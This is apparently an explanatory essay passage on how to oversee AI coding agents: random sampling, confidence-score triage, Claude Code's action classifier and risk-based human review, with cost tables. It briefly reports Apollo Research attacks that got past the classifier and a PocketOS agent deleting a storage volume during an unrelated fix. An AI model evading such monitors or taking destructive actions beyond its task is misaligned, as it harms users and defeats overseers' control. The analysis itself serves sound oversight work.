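Checking a random sample of an agent's work is useful for noticing that the agent has changed. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a day and a reviewer who catches 90% of failures checks 50 of them at random. If the agent fails 1% of the time, the reviewer finds a failure on about one day in three. If an update raises the failure rate to 10%, the reviewer has a 99% chance of finding at least one failure on the first day and would typically find four or five. But the other 950 tasks go unchecked, so sampling stops very few failures. It suits work where a mistake can still be corrected a day later.

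Some of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed have a second model give each response a confidence score. Experts check the responses with low scores and a random sample of the rest. This works better than checking a random sample alone if the scores separate good responses from bad ones, which agents' ratings of their own work often fail to do. The random sample is still needed to find errors that the second model rates highly.

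Automatic checks cost so little that they are worthwhile even when failures are rare. A check that costs 0.1 and catches 89% of failures is worth running unless the agent fails less than about once in 8,000 tasks. For the human reviewer who costs 10, that threshold is about once in 80. Claude Code's classifier also needs little human attention, because the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue when an action is blocked. The user has to approve actions by hand only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

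The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It does not check whether the finished code is correct, so its 89% can't be used as the detection rate of a code review. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with attacks designed to get past it, and it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

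Human review can become worthwhile again if people check only the risky tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of 1,000 tasks. An undetected failure loses 8,100 on 100 of the tasks and 100 on the other 900, so the average loss per undetected failure is still 900. A check costs 10 and catches 90% of failures.

| Tasks a person checks | Cost of checking | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
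| All 1,000 | 10,000 | 8,100 | −1,900 |
| Only the 100 risky ones | 1,000 | 7,290 | 6,290 |
| Only the 900 others | 9,000 | 810 | −8,190 |

Checking a tenth of the tasks prevents nine tenths of the avoidable loss. Each of these checks prevents a loss of about 73, so the reviewer could spend several times as long on each one and the checks would still be worthwhile. Even a reviewer who catches only 17%, as the testers did early in a session, would prevent a loss of about 14 per check, which covers the cost. A reviewer who catches 5%, as the testers did on later prompts, would prevent only about 4 per check, and the checks would lose money again.

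Sorting tasks by risk is most likely to fail because the operator has to know in advance which tasks are risky. PocketOS's agent was fixing a login problem in a test system, which few people would have listed as dangerous. Sorting by action instead would have worked better there, since a command to delete a storage volume is easy to recognise whatever the agent's task.

Few developers seem to sort their reviewing this way yet. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, but only 25% used it to decide which changes within a pull request to focus on, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.
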